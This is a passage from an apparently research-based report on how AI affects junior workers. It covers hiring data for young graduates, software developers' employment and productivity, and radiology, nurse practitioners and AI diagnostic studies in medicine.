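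*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes three further studies that found little or no effect specific to the young. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Both that result and the payroll figures can be true if graduates take jobs in less exposed occupations, much as young women who could no longer become telephone operators became typists. That shift would still matter to a law graduate who ended up in a job that needed no law degree.

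Ando and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund studied online job adverts in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, adverts for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others, but the fall was not significantly larger for junior posts than for senior ones. This is the most direct evidence against the view that AI reduces junior hiring more than senior hiring, although an average over so many economies could hide an effect in the few where firms use AI heavily.

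In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that AI exposure was associated with lower employment among people aged 20 to 29, but the link was not statistically significant after they controlled for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause. German firms may also have been using too little AI for a large effect to appear. Only 24 per cent of them were using generative AI in 2025, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a briefing from IWH, an economic research institute in Halle.

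In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in American job adverts. One reason may be that few jobs are highly exposed to AI. According to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, 40 per cent of workers are in occupations with no exposure by the study's measure. The result agrees with the payroll finding of no widespread displacement, but it covers job adverts overall, not the share for junior roles.

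### What managers say they will do

In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and professional services. They asked each manager to imagine a long-term need for more capacity in work that entry-level staff usually do. They told some managers, chosen at random, that the tasks were standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries, and told the others that the tasks needed judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations.

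On a scale from 1 to 5, managers rated their likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior at about 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for complex ones. They rated the importance of having a person review AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks and 0.15 points higher for complex ones. Managers were randomly assigned to read about one type of task or the other, so the difference in complexity must have caused the difference in answers. A junior's risk therefore seems to depend more on their tasks than on their rank, but many careers begin with standardised tasks.

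Before reading the scenario, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their own hiring over the next two years.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 6% | 10% |

Managers expected to hire fewer juniors and fewer seniors, with a larger reduction for juniors, although Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more seniors to supervise the AI. Seniors may therefore gain relative to juniors and still face a weaker job market.

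Firms with falling revenue that expected a further fall were also more likely to think AI would reduce their entry-level hiring: 42 per cent thought so, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with more mixed results. Perhaps struggling firms are keener to save money with AI. They may also be blaming AI for some cuts they would have made anyway, so an employer's explanation for hiring fewer juniors is not very reliable. The experiment has a similar limit, because it measured what managers said about an imaginary vacancy, and real decisions depend on wages, applicants and the cost of the software.

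### How to tell the causes apart

The best test would be to give AI to some firms at random and compare how many juniors they and other firms hired. The introduction of dial telephones came close to this because it happened at different times in different places. But ChatGPT became available to everyone on the same day, and firms chose how much to use it.

Comparing places with more and less AI use can partly test whether AI is reducing junior employment. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states that used Claude most. But these states may also have more remote work and more technology companies. Matching payrolls to each firm's spending on AI would help, but firms are anonymous in ADP's data.

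Over the next few years, the rival explanations should lead to different results.

| If the main cause is | Then |
|---|---|
| Interest rates | Hiring of young people in exposed jobs recovers after rates fall |
| Remote work | Firms that bring staff back to the office hire more juniors again, and jobs that people must do on site show no gap |
| Disrupted education | The gap follows the pandemic generation into their late twenties, and later graduates do better |
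| AI | Each new group of graduates meets the same problem, and the gap grows most where firms give AI whole tasks |

Researchers could run the test for remote work soonest, because firms have called staff back at different times. A convincing test would need to compare firms that use similar amounts of AI.

### Where the balance of evidence lies

Job prospects for young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have very probably worsened since 2022, mostly because hiring has slowed. Payroll, résumé and Census Bureau records all support this, and the Swedish study found a smaller effect of the same kind. AI is probably one of the causes. The employment gap in the payroll records is largest where people hand tasks over to AI, and junior employment at firms adopting AI began to fall about two quarters after they first advertised for someone to introduce it.

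It is much less certain that AI is the main cause. Remote work explains the pattern better than AI does in one of the largest datasets, and other factors probably caused much of the decline before 2024. Allowing for education alone halves the payroll estimate of 19 per cent, so that figure is closer to an upper limit on AI's effect so far than to a best guess.

The effect also differs between the three outcomes that matter for a profession's tiers: headcount, pay and mobility. The junior tier has fewer people than it would otherwise have had, but their pay has changed little, at least in the payroll records. Entering the profession has become harder, while people already in it are as likely to move up as before, or slightly more so.

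Most of these studies cover a period when AI was far less capable than it is now. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, for example, end in March 2025, when METR's time horizon for the best models was only about an hour. A study that finds no effect in 2023 or 2024 is therefore weak evidence about what graduates will face in 2027.

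## Why has software development grown while its youngest workers have lost ground?

People use AI for software work more than for almost anything else. Two Federal Reserve economists, Crane and Soto (2026), report in *AI and Coder Employment* that computer and mathematical occupations accounted for over a third of requests to Anthropic's Claude in early 2025, but only 3.4 per cent of American workers. Yet the number of American software developers has kept growing, while the number in their early twenties has fallen sharply. Young developers are a small part of the profession, so growth among more experienced people has outweighed the decline.

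### The official counts

The most quoted count of software developers, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), rose 10 per cent from 1.53 million in May 2022 to 1.69 million in May 2025, though only 2 per cent in the final year. The count comes from a government survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed and is slow to show changes because each estimate draws on three years of responses.

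A separate household survey, in which people report their own jobs, includes them. It counted 2.08 million developers in 2024 (*Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*) and 2.25 million in 2025 (*Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*), according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bessen puts the number at a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. The newer data therefore confirm the growth, but its pace remains uncertain.

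The employer and household surveys show opposite trends for "computer programmers", a separate official occupation for people who mainly write and test code. The blog post *AI has torched the market for junior programmers* notes that their number fell by 16 per cent in a year in the employer survey, and concludes that AI is replacing people who write code to someone else's specification. But in the household survey their number rose by 14 per cent, to 381,000, about four times the employers' count. Many people who call themselves programmers probably work for employers that call them developers, so part of the fall may be a change of job title.

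Developers' average pay was $132,930 in May 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023). By May 2025 it had risen 11 per cent to $148,100, compared with a 13 per cent rise across all occupations. Developers' pay therefore fell slightly relative to other workers', even though a more experienced workforce would normally raise the average.

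### A small group in a large profession

Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 19 per cent from its late-2022 peak, while employment in every age group over 30 had grown. The fall was fastest in 2024 and early 2025, when coding tools were progressing from completing lines of code to completing whole tasks. These figures are approximate because the blog post read them off a chart of ADP payroll data in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (November 2025 edition).

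This 19 per cent fall in the number of young developers is a different measure from the 19 per cent gap between more and less exposed young workers described earlier. The August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues plots developers by age without stating percentages.

The blog post estimates that this age group makes up about 8 per cent of developers and that total developer employment rose by 4.4 per cent over the same period. Those figures imply the following changes for every 100 developers in October 2022.

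| | October 2022 | September 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25 | 8 | 6.5 | −19% |
| All other ages | 92 | 97.9 | +6% |
| Total | 100 | 104.4 | +4% |

For every 100 developer jobs at the start, the youngest group lost 1.5 and the older groups gained almost 6. If young developers' employment had grown as fast as everyone else's, total employment would have risen by 6.4%, only 2 percentage points more than it did. But the number of older developers for each young one rose from about 11 to 15.

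The group is a similar size in the household survey. In 2024, 129,000 developers, or 6 per cent of the total, were aged 20 to 24.

The youngest group also shrinks as its members get older. A developer who was 24 in October 2022 had moved into the next age group by 2025. Firms have to keep hiring young developers to keep the group the same size, so it shrinks quickly when they stop.

Two events specific to software may also have reduced hiring and so contributed to young developers' losses. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and from 2022 American firms had to spread their tax deductions for software development over several years. But young people in other jobs exposed to AI fared just as badly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers barely changed. Excluding technology firms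 reduced it by about a seventh.

### Slower growth across coding jobs

Crane and Soto asked whether the number of "coders" had grown more slowly since ChatGPT's release. They counted workers in every occupation where programming is an important skill, including web developers and database administrators. Software developers make up a little over a third of the group.

The number of coders grew by almost 5 per cent a year before November 2022 and has grown by about 1 per cent a year since. Some of this slowdown could come from a bad period for the industries that employ coders rather than from a change in coding itself. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's workforce. If employment in banking grew by 2 per cent, for example, they assumed that the number of coders in banks would grow by 2 per cent too.

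Since ChatGPT came out, annual growth in coding jobs has been about 3 percentage points below that benchmark. Over three years, this adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, since many potential coders would have found other work, perhaps as managers who still use their coding skills.

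The estimate is fairly fragile. When Crane and Soto made the definition of a coder narrower or broader, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. A formal test also dated the change to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, although the gap widened mainly from mid-2024.

The slowdown was also uneven across industries. In those where over a tenth of the staff are coders, such as software publishing, the number of coders has been flat since late 2022. In other industries, the number has stayed close to its pre-pandemic trend. A graduate who applies only to software companies may therefore think the whole profession is doing worse than it is.

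### Job adverts since coding agents appeared

In late February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and edit software by itself. Between then and June 2026, American job adverts for developers rose by almost 15 per cent, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7 per cent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Developers' share of adverts also rose in most of the other large economies it studied, though not in Germany or France.

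Job adverts for developers were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level. They had fallen by more than half during 2022 and 2023, so some recovery was likely with or without AI agents. The occupations most exposed to AI had the largest falls in adverts between 2022 and 2026, but generally also the largest rebounds in the last year of that period.

Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in developer adverts between May 2025 and May 2026. Adverts for other roles must therefore have risen too, though some of those would have been for mid-career developers. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent of the increase, and many of them were also senior. *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that over 47 per cent of developer adverts mentioned AI by April 2026, and that employers were paying extra for AI skills.

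### Why the measures disagree

Job adverts measure how many people employers are trying to hire, but headcount also depends on how many leave. This imaginary company starts with 100 developers and makes one hire for every advert.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Developers who leave | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Developers at the end of the year | 108 | 112 | 118 |
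| Growth in headcount | 8% | 4% | 5% |

In the second year adverts fall by 40 per cent and growth halves, but the company has more developers than ever. In the third year adverts recover by 17 per cent and are still 30 per cent below where they started. If all the new hires are senior, the number of young developers falls throughout, because the existing ones get older and no young hires replace them.

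Job adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring, because one advert may cover several vacancies and some never lead to a hire. Indeed's figures are still useful because they respond to changes within weeks, while the official employer survey takes years to reflect them fully. But a rise in adverts after a deep slump is weak evidence that the profession as a whole is growing faster.

### More software from each developer

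As with earlier automation, higher productivity adds jobs only if demand grows faster than productivity. Bessen measured productivity as the value of American software output per developer, adjusted for price changes. It rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, but total output grew faster, by about 9.3 per cent a year, so employment rose.

Much of this happened before generative AI, as developers adopted automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software. Productivity grew by 3.9 per cent a year before 2022 and by 6 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. Bessen calls this evidence preliminary. It covers only three years and depends on estimates of software prices, which are hard to compare over time because products keep changing.

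A shift towards experienced staff would raise output per developer even without better tools, but probably not by much. If a young developer produces half as much as an older one, the change in age mix shown above would add only about 1 per cent to output per developer.

Bessen's result helps explain why the profession has grown, but it gives no reason to expect every tier to grow. A company that wants twice as much software could hire more senior developers and give them AI agents instead of junior colleagues.

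### From writing code to checking it

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that its engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. The figure does not measure Claude's share of the engineering, because an engineer who decides what to build and rejects bad drafts may contribute no code. AI probably writes a smaller share of the code at most other employers, since Anthropic sells the tool and knows it unusually well.

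Directing and reviewing used to be mainly a senior developer's job. If juniors now have to do both from the start, employers have a reason to want them to have more experience.

Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found signs of this in American job adverts. They counted an advert as junior if it asked for up to three years' experience and senior if it asked for four or more. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior developer adverts fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to senior ones. Junior adverts held up better in other computer occupations, and there was no clear change in mechanical engineering.

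The average experience that developer adverts asked for rose by about four months, from 5.30 to 5.64 years. Almost all of the rise came from employers asking for more experience under the same job titles. The two findings overlap because an advert that asked for three years' experience in 2022 and four in 2023 moves from the junior group to the senior one, even if the job itself has not changed. For an applicant with three years' experience, though, the effect is much the same as if the vacancy had disappeared.

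The evidence that juniors now need better judgement is weaker. Westby and colleagues projected earlier trends forward and compared them with what happened. Among adverts that asked for problem-solving, the junior share was 3.6 percentage points higher than projected, and for attention to detail it was 2 points higher. The apparent 21-point gain for communication skills arose mainly because the projected trend had fallen to zero.

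AI skills did not protect junior developers at first. Between October 2022 and October 2024, the number of junior developer adverts asking for AI skills fell from 1,915 to 1,029, or by 46 per cent, while the equivalent senior adverts fell by 9 per cent. (The paper's figure for juniors, 86.1 per cent, apparently comes from dividing the fall by the 2024 number.)

AI may not be the main reason for these changes. Employers tend to ask for more experience when they have plenty of applicants, and software had just been through a hiring boom and slump that mechanical engineering largely missed. Adverts for junior jobs also began to fall almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when it could do much less of a junior's job than AI agents can now. The relative fall was largest at the biggest firms, which fits either explanation, since big firms tend to adopt new technology early and some had hired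 heavily during the pandemic.

Employers have since responded very differently. According to the blog post, IBM is tripling its entry-level hiring and giving juniors more work with customers and on specifications, while Salesforce hired no engineers in its last financial year.

### Could demand for developers run out?

Bessen thinks developers are unlikely to face mass unemployment soon, because people still want new software and firms still need humans to design and check it. But the balance between output and productivity could easily change.

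If output grows by 9.3 per cent a year and productivity by 6 per cent, employers need about 3 per cent more developers each year. If output growth slows to 5 per cent, they need about 1 per cent fewer. They would also need fewer if productivity growth doubled to 12 per cent and output growth stayed at 9.3 per cent, although cheaper software would probably lead customers to buy more.

People are producing more software. Submissions of new apps to Apple's App Store rose by 24 per cent in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. However, the blog post cites an estimate from the software company Vercel that 63 per cent of those who build software by describing it to an AI system are not developers. A marketing manager who makes a sales dashboard this way adds to the supply of software without adding a developer's job.

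This resembles what happened in translation, where machines met much of the new demand. It would probably hurt juniors and freelancers first, because small websites and simple internal tools are the easiest for customers to make themselves. If demand for software stopped growing, seniors would suffer too. Juniors would still be affected sooner, because a company can stop recruiting at once but usually takes longer to lay off experienced staff.

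### Jobs that depend on AI investment

In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035, partly because of the development of AI software. Some of today's hiring may therefore depend on companies continuing to spend heavily on AI.

Crane and Soto think the direct effect is small. In early 2026 they put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Even six times that number, to allow for start-ups and the AI teams at other large companies, would be less than 2 per cent of American coders.

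But 90,000 is also equal to more than half the increase in developers between 2022 and 2025. That comparison overstates the AI companies' contribution, because some of their staff are not coders, work abroad or joined before 2022. Still, it shows that an industry can employ a small share of a profession and account for much of its growth. Indeed's finding that AI roles made up 37 per cent of the recent rise in job adverts supports this.

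A fall in AI investment would hit experienced specialists first, because they have gained most from the recent hiring. Some would then apply for ordinary development jobs, so juniors would face stronger competition.

### If AI can also review the code

Senior developers have done better than junior ones partly because someone has to check the code AI writes. The blog post cites a 2025 study by the security company Veracode in which 45 per cent of AI-generated code failed basic security tests. But software can run many such tests without a person, and AI has improved fastest on tasks with checkable answers. Reviewing code may therefore be easier to automate than other senior work.

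Suppose an AI reviewer can safely approve 80 per cent of changes and passes the rest to a person. The average change then needs a fifth as much human reviewing time, so the company needs fewer hours of human review unless it makes five times as many changes. This would reduce the work available to the senior tier, including people who had moved from writing code to checking it.

Juniors might benefit, because a company could trust them with harder work if a reliable AI reviewer caught their mistakes. Autor and Thompson's model predicts easier entry of this kind when machines take over the hardest tasks. But the company might instead decide that it needs neither the junior nor the human reviewer, and keep only the people who choose what to build and deal with failures the AI reviewer misses. Automated tests are less able to judge whether a program does what the customer needed, so that part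 of a senior's job should last longer than checking for bugs.

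## Has AI changed who does what in medicine?

Hospitals often can't give work to an AI agent as soon as they trust its results, as a software company can, because licences and payment rules reserve much of the work for particular people. There are more radiologists than a decade ago, and they earn more, even though their jobs once looked the most vulnerable to AI. Nurse practitioners have taken over a good deal of doctors' work, but that shift began decades before AI could help with it.

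### Hinton's prediction

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Since then the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A doctor who began the five or six years of specialist training in 2016 would have finished during a shortage of radiologists.

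Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. That narrower claim was more accurate. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that by 2017 an AI model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than a panel of radiologists. The larger mistake was assuming that the job would disappear once software could do its best-known task.

Other counts show faster growth. The number of radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, rose by 17 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). But the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only slightly, from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

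### Why radiologists are still busy

Doctors order more scans than they used to. Radiologists' case loads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, or by 31 per cent according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. The population is ageing, more people have insurance, and AI has helped to make scans quicker and cheaper.

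Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At one Vancouver hospital, radiologists became 27 per cent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive with CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent. Mousa sees this as elastic demand, with use rising mostly because waits became shorter. Reports on emergency patients' X-rays had typically taken more than three days, and digital systems halved that time.

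Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists in three hospitals spent 36 per cent of their time on it in 2012, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. But some radiologists do little except read. Jeff Chang, who used to work night shifts for emergency departments, read 150 to 200 imaging studies per shift. The table shows why this difference matters, assuming that AI halves reading time and that the number of scans and radiologists' other work both grow by 30 per cent.

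| Share of time spent reading | Time saved per scan | Change in total hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 18% | +7% |
| 90% | 45% | −28% |

The same software could therefore make a hospital's own radiologists slightly busier while cutting the work of radiologists who read scans all day by more than a quarter.

Current tools save much less time than that. Software from Chang's company, Rad AI, drafts the conclusions of reports, which the company says saves close to an hour a shift. Most image-reading tools look for one condition in one type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's data. Radiologists therefore still do most of the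 work, even though 1,041 of the 1,357 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are for radiology, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted on Willison's blog, offers a different explanation. He knows of no task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. But the poor results at unfamiliar hospitals suggest a simpler explanation, that AI beats radiologists in tests and is less reliable in practice.

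Payment rules, regulation and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one, and malpractice insurers often refuse to cover software that works alone. A hospital therefore saves money only if AI makes its radiologists faster.

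Finally, radiologists are slow to train. Each needs a residency, a paid training post in a hospital, and in 1997 Congress capped the number that Medicare funds. Even so, radiology added about a third more residencies between 2010 and 2025. If it adds no more, the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7 per cent between 2023 and 2055, and the number of scans by 17 to 27 per cent, according to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*. At those rates, the shortage would persist unless AI greatly reduces the time each scan takes.

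### Is radiology a good guide to other jobs?

West (2025) argues in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law protects radiologists in ways most workers can't expect, so radiology is not good evidence that AI won't replace professionals, though many people cite it as such. West checked a random sample of ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use for themselves. Only one had a billing code, and hospitals could charge for it only together with human work.

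A reader of West's post replied that patients were never likely to buy such software, and that a more realistic threat is a hospital taking the scans itself and sending them to an AI company instead of a radiologist. The reader also suggested that the rules may exist because the software isn't good enough yet, in which case regulators could relax them as it improves.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, which disputes the claim. Katz has a budget to balance, but his opinion matters because hospital chiefs would make the decision. If he is right, rules are keeping demand for radiologists higher than it would otherwise be, and developers and translators have no equivalent rules.

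### Pay as a test

West also points out that headcount is a weak test of demand when the supply of workers is limited. Suppose a region has 100 radiologists and cannot quickly train more. If its hospitals want 110, competition for staff pushes pay up. If AI then reduces the number they want to 90, pay falls, but the hospitals may still employ all 100 at the lower rate. Headcount is then unchanged, and only pay shows that demand has fallen.

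Radiologists' pay rose by 9 per cent in 2025 in a survey by the medical website Medscape (Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*), compared with about 3 per cent for all physicians (Fierce Healthcare's *Physician compensation up 3% in 2025, but not all specialties saw raises*). Only about 177 radiologists took part in the Medscape survey, but a separate survey by Doximity, a network for doctors, found a rise of 7.5 per cent the year before (AuntMinnie's *Doximity*). Mousa's figures imply that radiologists earned an average of about $350,000 in 2015, so their pay has since risen by roughly 60 per cent, or about 20 per cent after inflation.

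Waiting times also suggest a shortage. The average time to interpret a Medicare patient's scan rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* (Becker's Hospital Review). For CT scans it more than quadrupled. If AI had created a surplus of radiologists, waiting times should have fallen.

Demand for radiologists has therefore grown faster than supply. AI may still have slowed the rise in pay. Annual pay can also rise while radiologists earn less for each scan. Between 2005 and 2021, Medicare's payments to radiologists per patient fell by 29.1 per cent after inflation, while services per patient rose by 13 per cent, according to the American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin. That works out at 37 per cent less for each unit of service.

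AI did not cause this fall, most of which came before modern AI. Medicare has a fixed budget for such payments and cuts its fees when doctors provide more services. The same rule could limit how much radiologists gain from AI, because Medicare may pay them less for each scan if they use AI to read more of them.

### What AI can diagnose now

Most radiology tools answer one question about one image, but newer systems work through a whole diagnosis. Microsoft published a study of one of them, MAI-DxO, in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

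MAI-DxO has a language model play the parts of five doctors. The first ranks the most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses tests to tell them apart. The third looks for contrary evidence, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the fifth checks for mistakes. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system decides what to ask or order next after seeing each result, whereas most medical AI considers all the information at once.

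An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the simulation. Each of 304 published cases began with two or three sentences about a patient. The AI system or doctor could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate AI model, which had the full case file, supplied the answers and made up plausible results for tests that the file did not mention. Another model marked the final diagnosis, accepting it if it would have led to much the same treatment as the published diagnosis.

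In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of care including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

Nobody in the simulation examined or treated a patient. Physical findings were given as text, so the test did not cover noticing that a patient looks unwell, finding a lump or persuading someone to take a drug. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the test also did not show whether patients would end up healthier.

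The hard cases also included no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. These matter a lot in general practice, where most complaints are minor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a serious disease, and an AI system wrongly flags it in 5 per cent of the rest. About 50 people would then face needless tests and worry.

The comparison with doctors was not entirely fair either. In the 2025 version, 21 generalists had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised this as artificial in *AI vs doctors*. In the Science study, reference materials raised doctors' scores on the hard cases from 22 to 36 per cent, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). But specialists and hospital teams, who normally handle such cases, did not take part.

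The study therefore shows that AI can beat a generalist working alone on problems that the generalist would normally refer to someone else. This still matters for the tiers, because a generalist with such a system might refer fewer patients. The technology is likely to improve even without further work by Microsoft. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), much of the gain came from better underlying models. The best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released better models.

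Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors at stages from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But these patients had already been treated, and the model relied on what hospital staff had written down. Microsoft has arranged a study with the same hospital that will involve current patients.

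HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models usually got the final diagnosis right but did worse at the earlier step of listing what might be wrong. A nurse practitioner or general practitioner needs that list to decide what to rule out and whom to refer.

### How nurse practitioners took over doctors' work

In 1965 the nurse Loretta Ford and the paediatrician Henry Silver started the first nurse practitioner programme, at the University of Colorado, partly because rural areas had too few doctors. More than half of American states now let nurse practitioners practise without a doctor's supervision. Since 1998 Medicare has paid them directly in all settings, usually at 85 per cent of a doctor's fee. The number of nurse practitioner jobs roughly doubled between 2016 and 2024, to about 300,000.

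Nurses who take on doctors' work in general practice seem to provide good care. *Nurses as Substitutes for Doctors in Primary Care* (Laurant et al., 2018) reviewed 18 randomised trials from several countries. Nurses' patients probably did as well as doctors' patients or better, and were slightly more satisfied. Nurses spent longer with each patient, and the effect on costs was unclear.

Nurse practitioners did worse in emergency care, which is harder. Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where chance often determined whether a patient saw a doctor or a nurse practitioner. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 per cent longer, had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days, and cost about 7 per cent more to treat. Yet individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen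 nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time.

Together, the two studies suggest that nurses can safely take over routine advice, but that the benefit shrinks as cases get harder. A good diagnostic system could help with these cases, especially if it reduced unnecessary tests.

The law also affects what each tier earns. Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, compared American states with different rules. Where only doctors could prescribe controlled drugs, nurse practitioners earned less and worked fewer hours, while doctors earned more and worked longer. A child's routine check-up cost 3 to 16 per cent more under stricter rules, with no sign of lower infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Doctors therefore have a financial reason to oppose wider powers for nurse practitioners, even if AI makes those powers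 safer.

### Has AI moved work between the tiers?

Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that better AI will tempt hospitals to replace a doctor with a nurse, or a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor. He told CNN, in the article GRASP Lab republished, that this might work in some cases but not for most of the conditions radiologists look for, such as cancer.

The clearest reduction in specialists' work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women, AI sorted the scans by risk, and most of the low-risk ones went to a single radiologist. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. A radiologist still read every scan, so AI mainly replaced the second reader. American clinics normally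 use only one reader, so they could not save work this way.

In a few cases AI lets generalists do a specialist's test. A program called IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and the FDA lets it do so without a doctor reading the image, so a general practice can offer a check that would otherwise need an eye specialist. But the program accepts only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. Mousa found that hospitals and clinics used such autonomous tools too rarely to affect doctors' workload.

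AI can also help less qualified clinicians do their existing work better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have less training than doctors, see most of the patients. An assistant built on an OpenAI model reviewed clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, though their patients were no more likely to report feeling better. OpenAI was a partner in the study. The clinical officers were already seeing these patients, so no work moved from one tier to another.

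Patients may have more trouble using AI by themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full descriptions directly, the AI models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Those using the models often left out important details or did not act on a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but patients would still have to describe their symptoms and judge the advice.

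None of these studies measured whether AI changed the number of doctors or nurses, their pay or how easily they could advance. Job statistics cannot show whether work has moved between doctors and nurse practitioners, because they include how many of each there are but not which patients they treated. Insurance claims could provide a better test. If AI is moving work to lower tiers, clinics that adopt it should refer fewer patients with the same complaints to specialists, and their nurse practitioners should treat more of the difficult cases. In most places the law still requires a licensed clinician to make these decisions, although Utah has begun to let AI renew some prescriptions.

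## Who loses work when legal and accounting advice gets cheaper?

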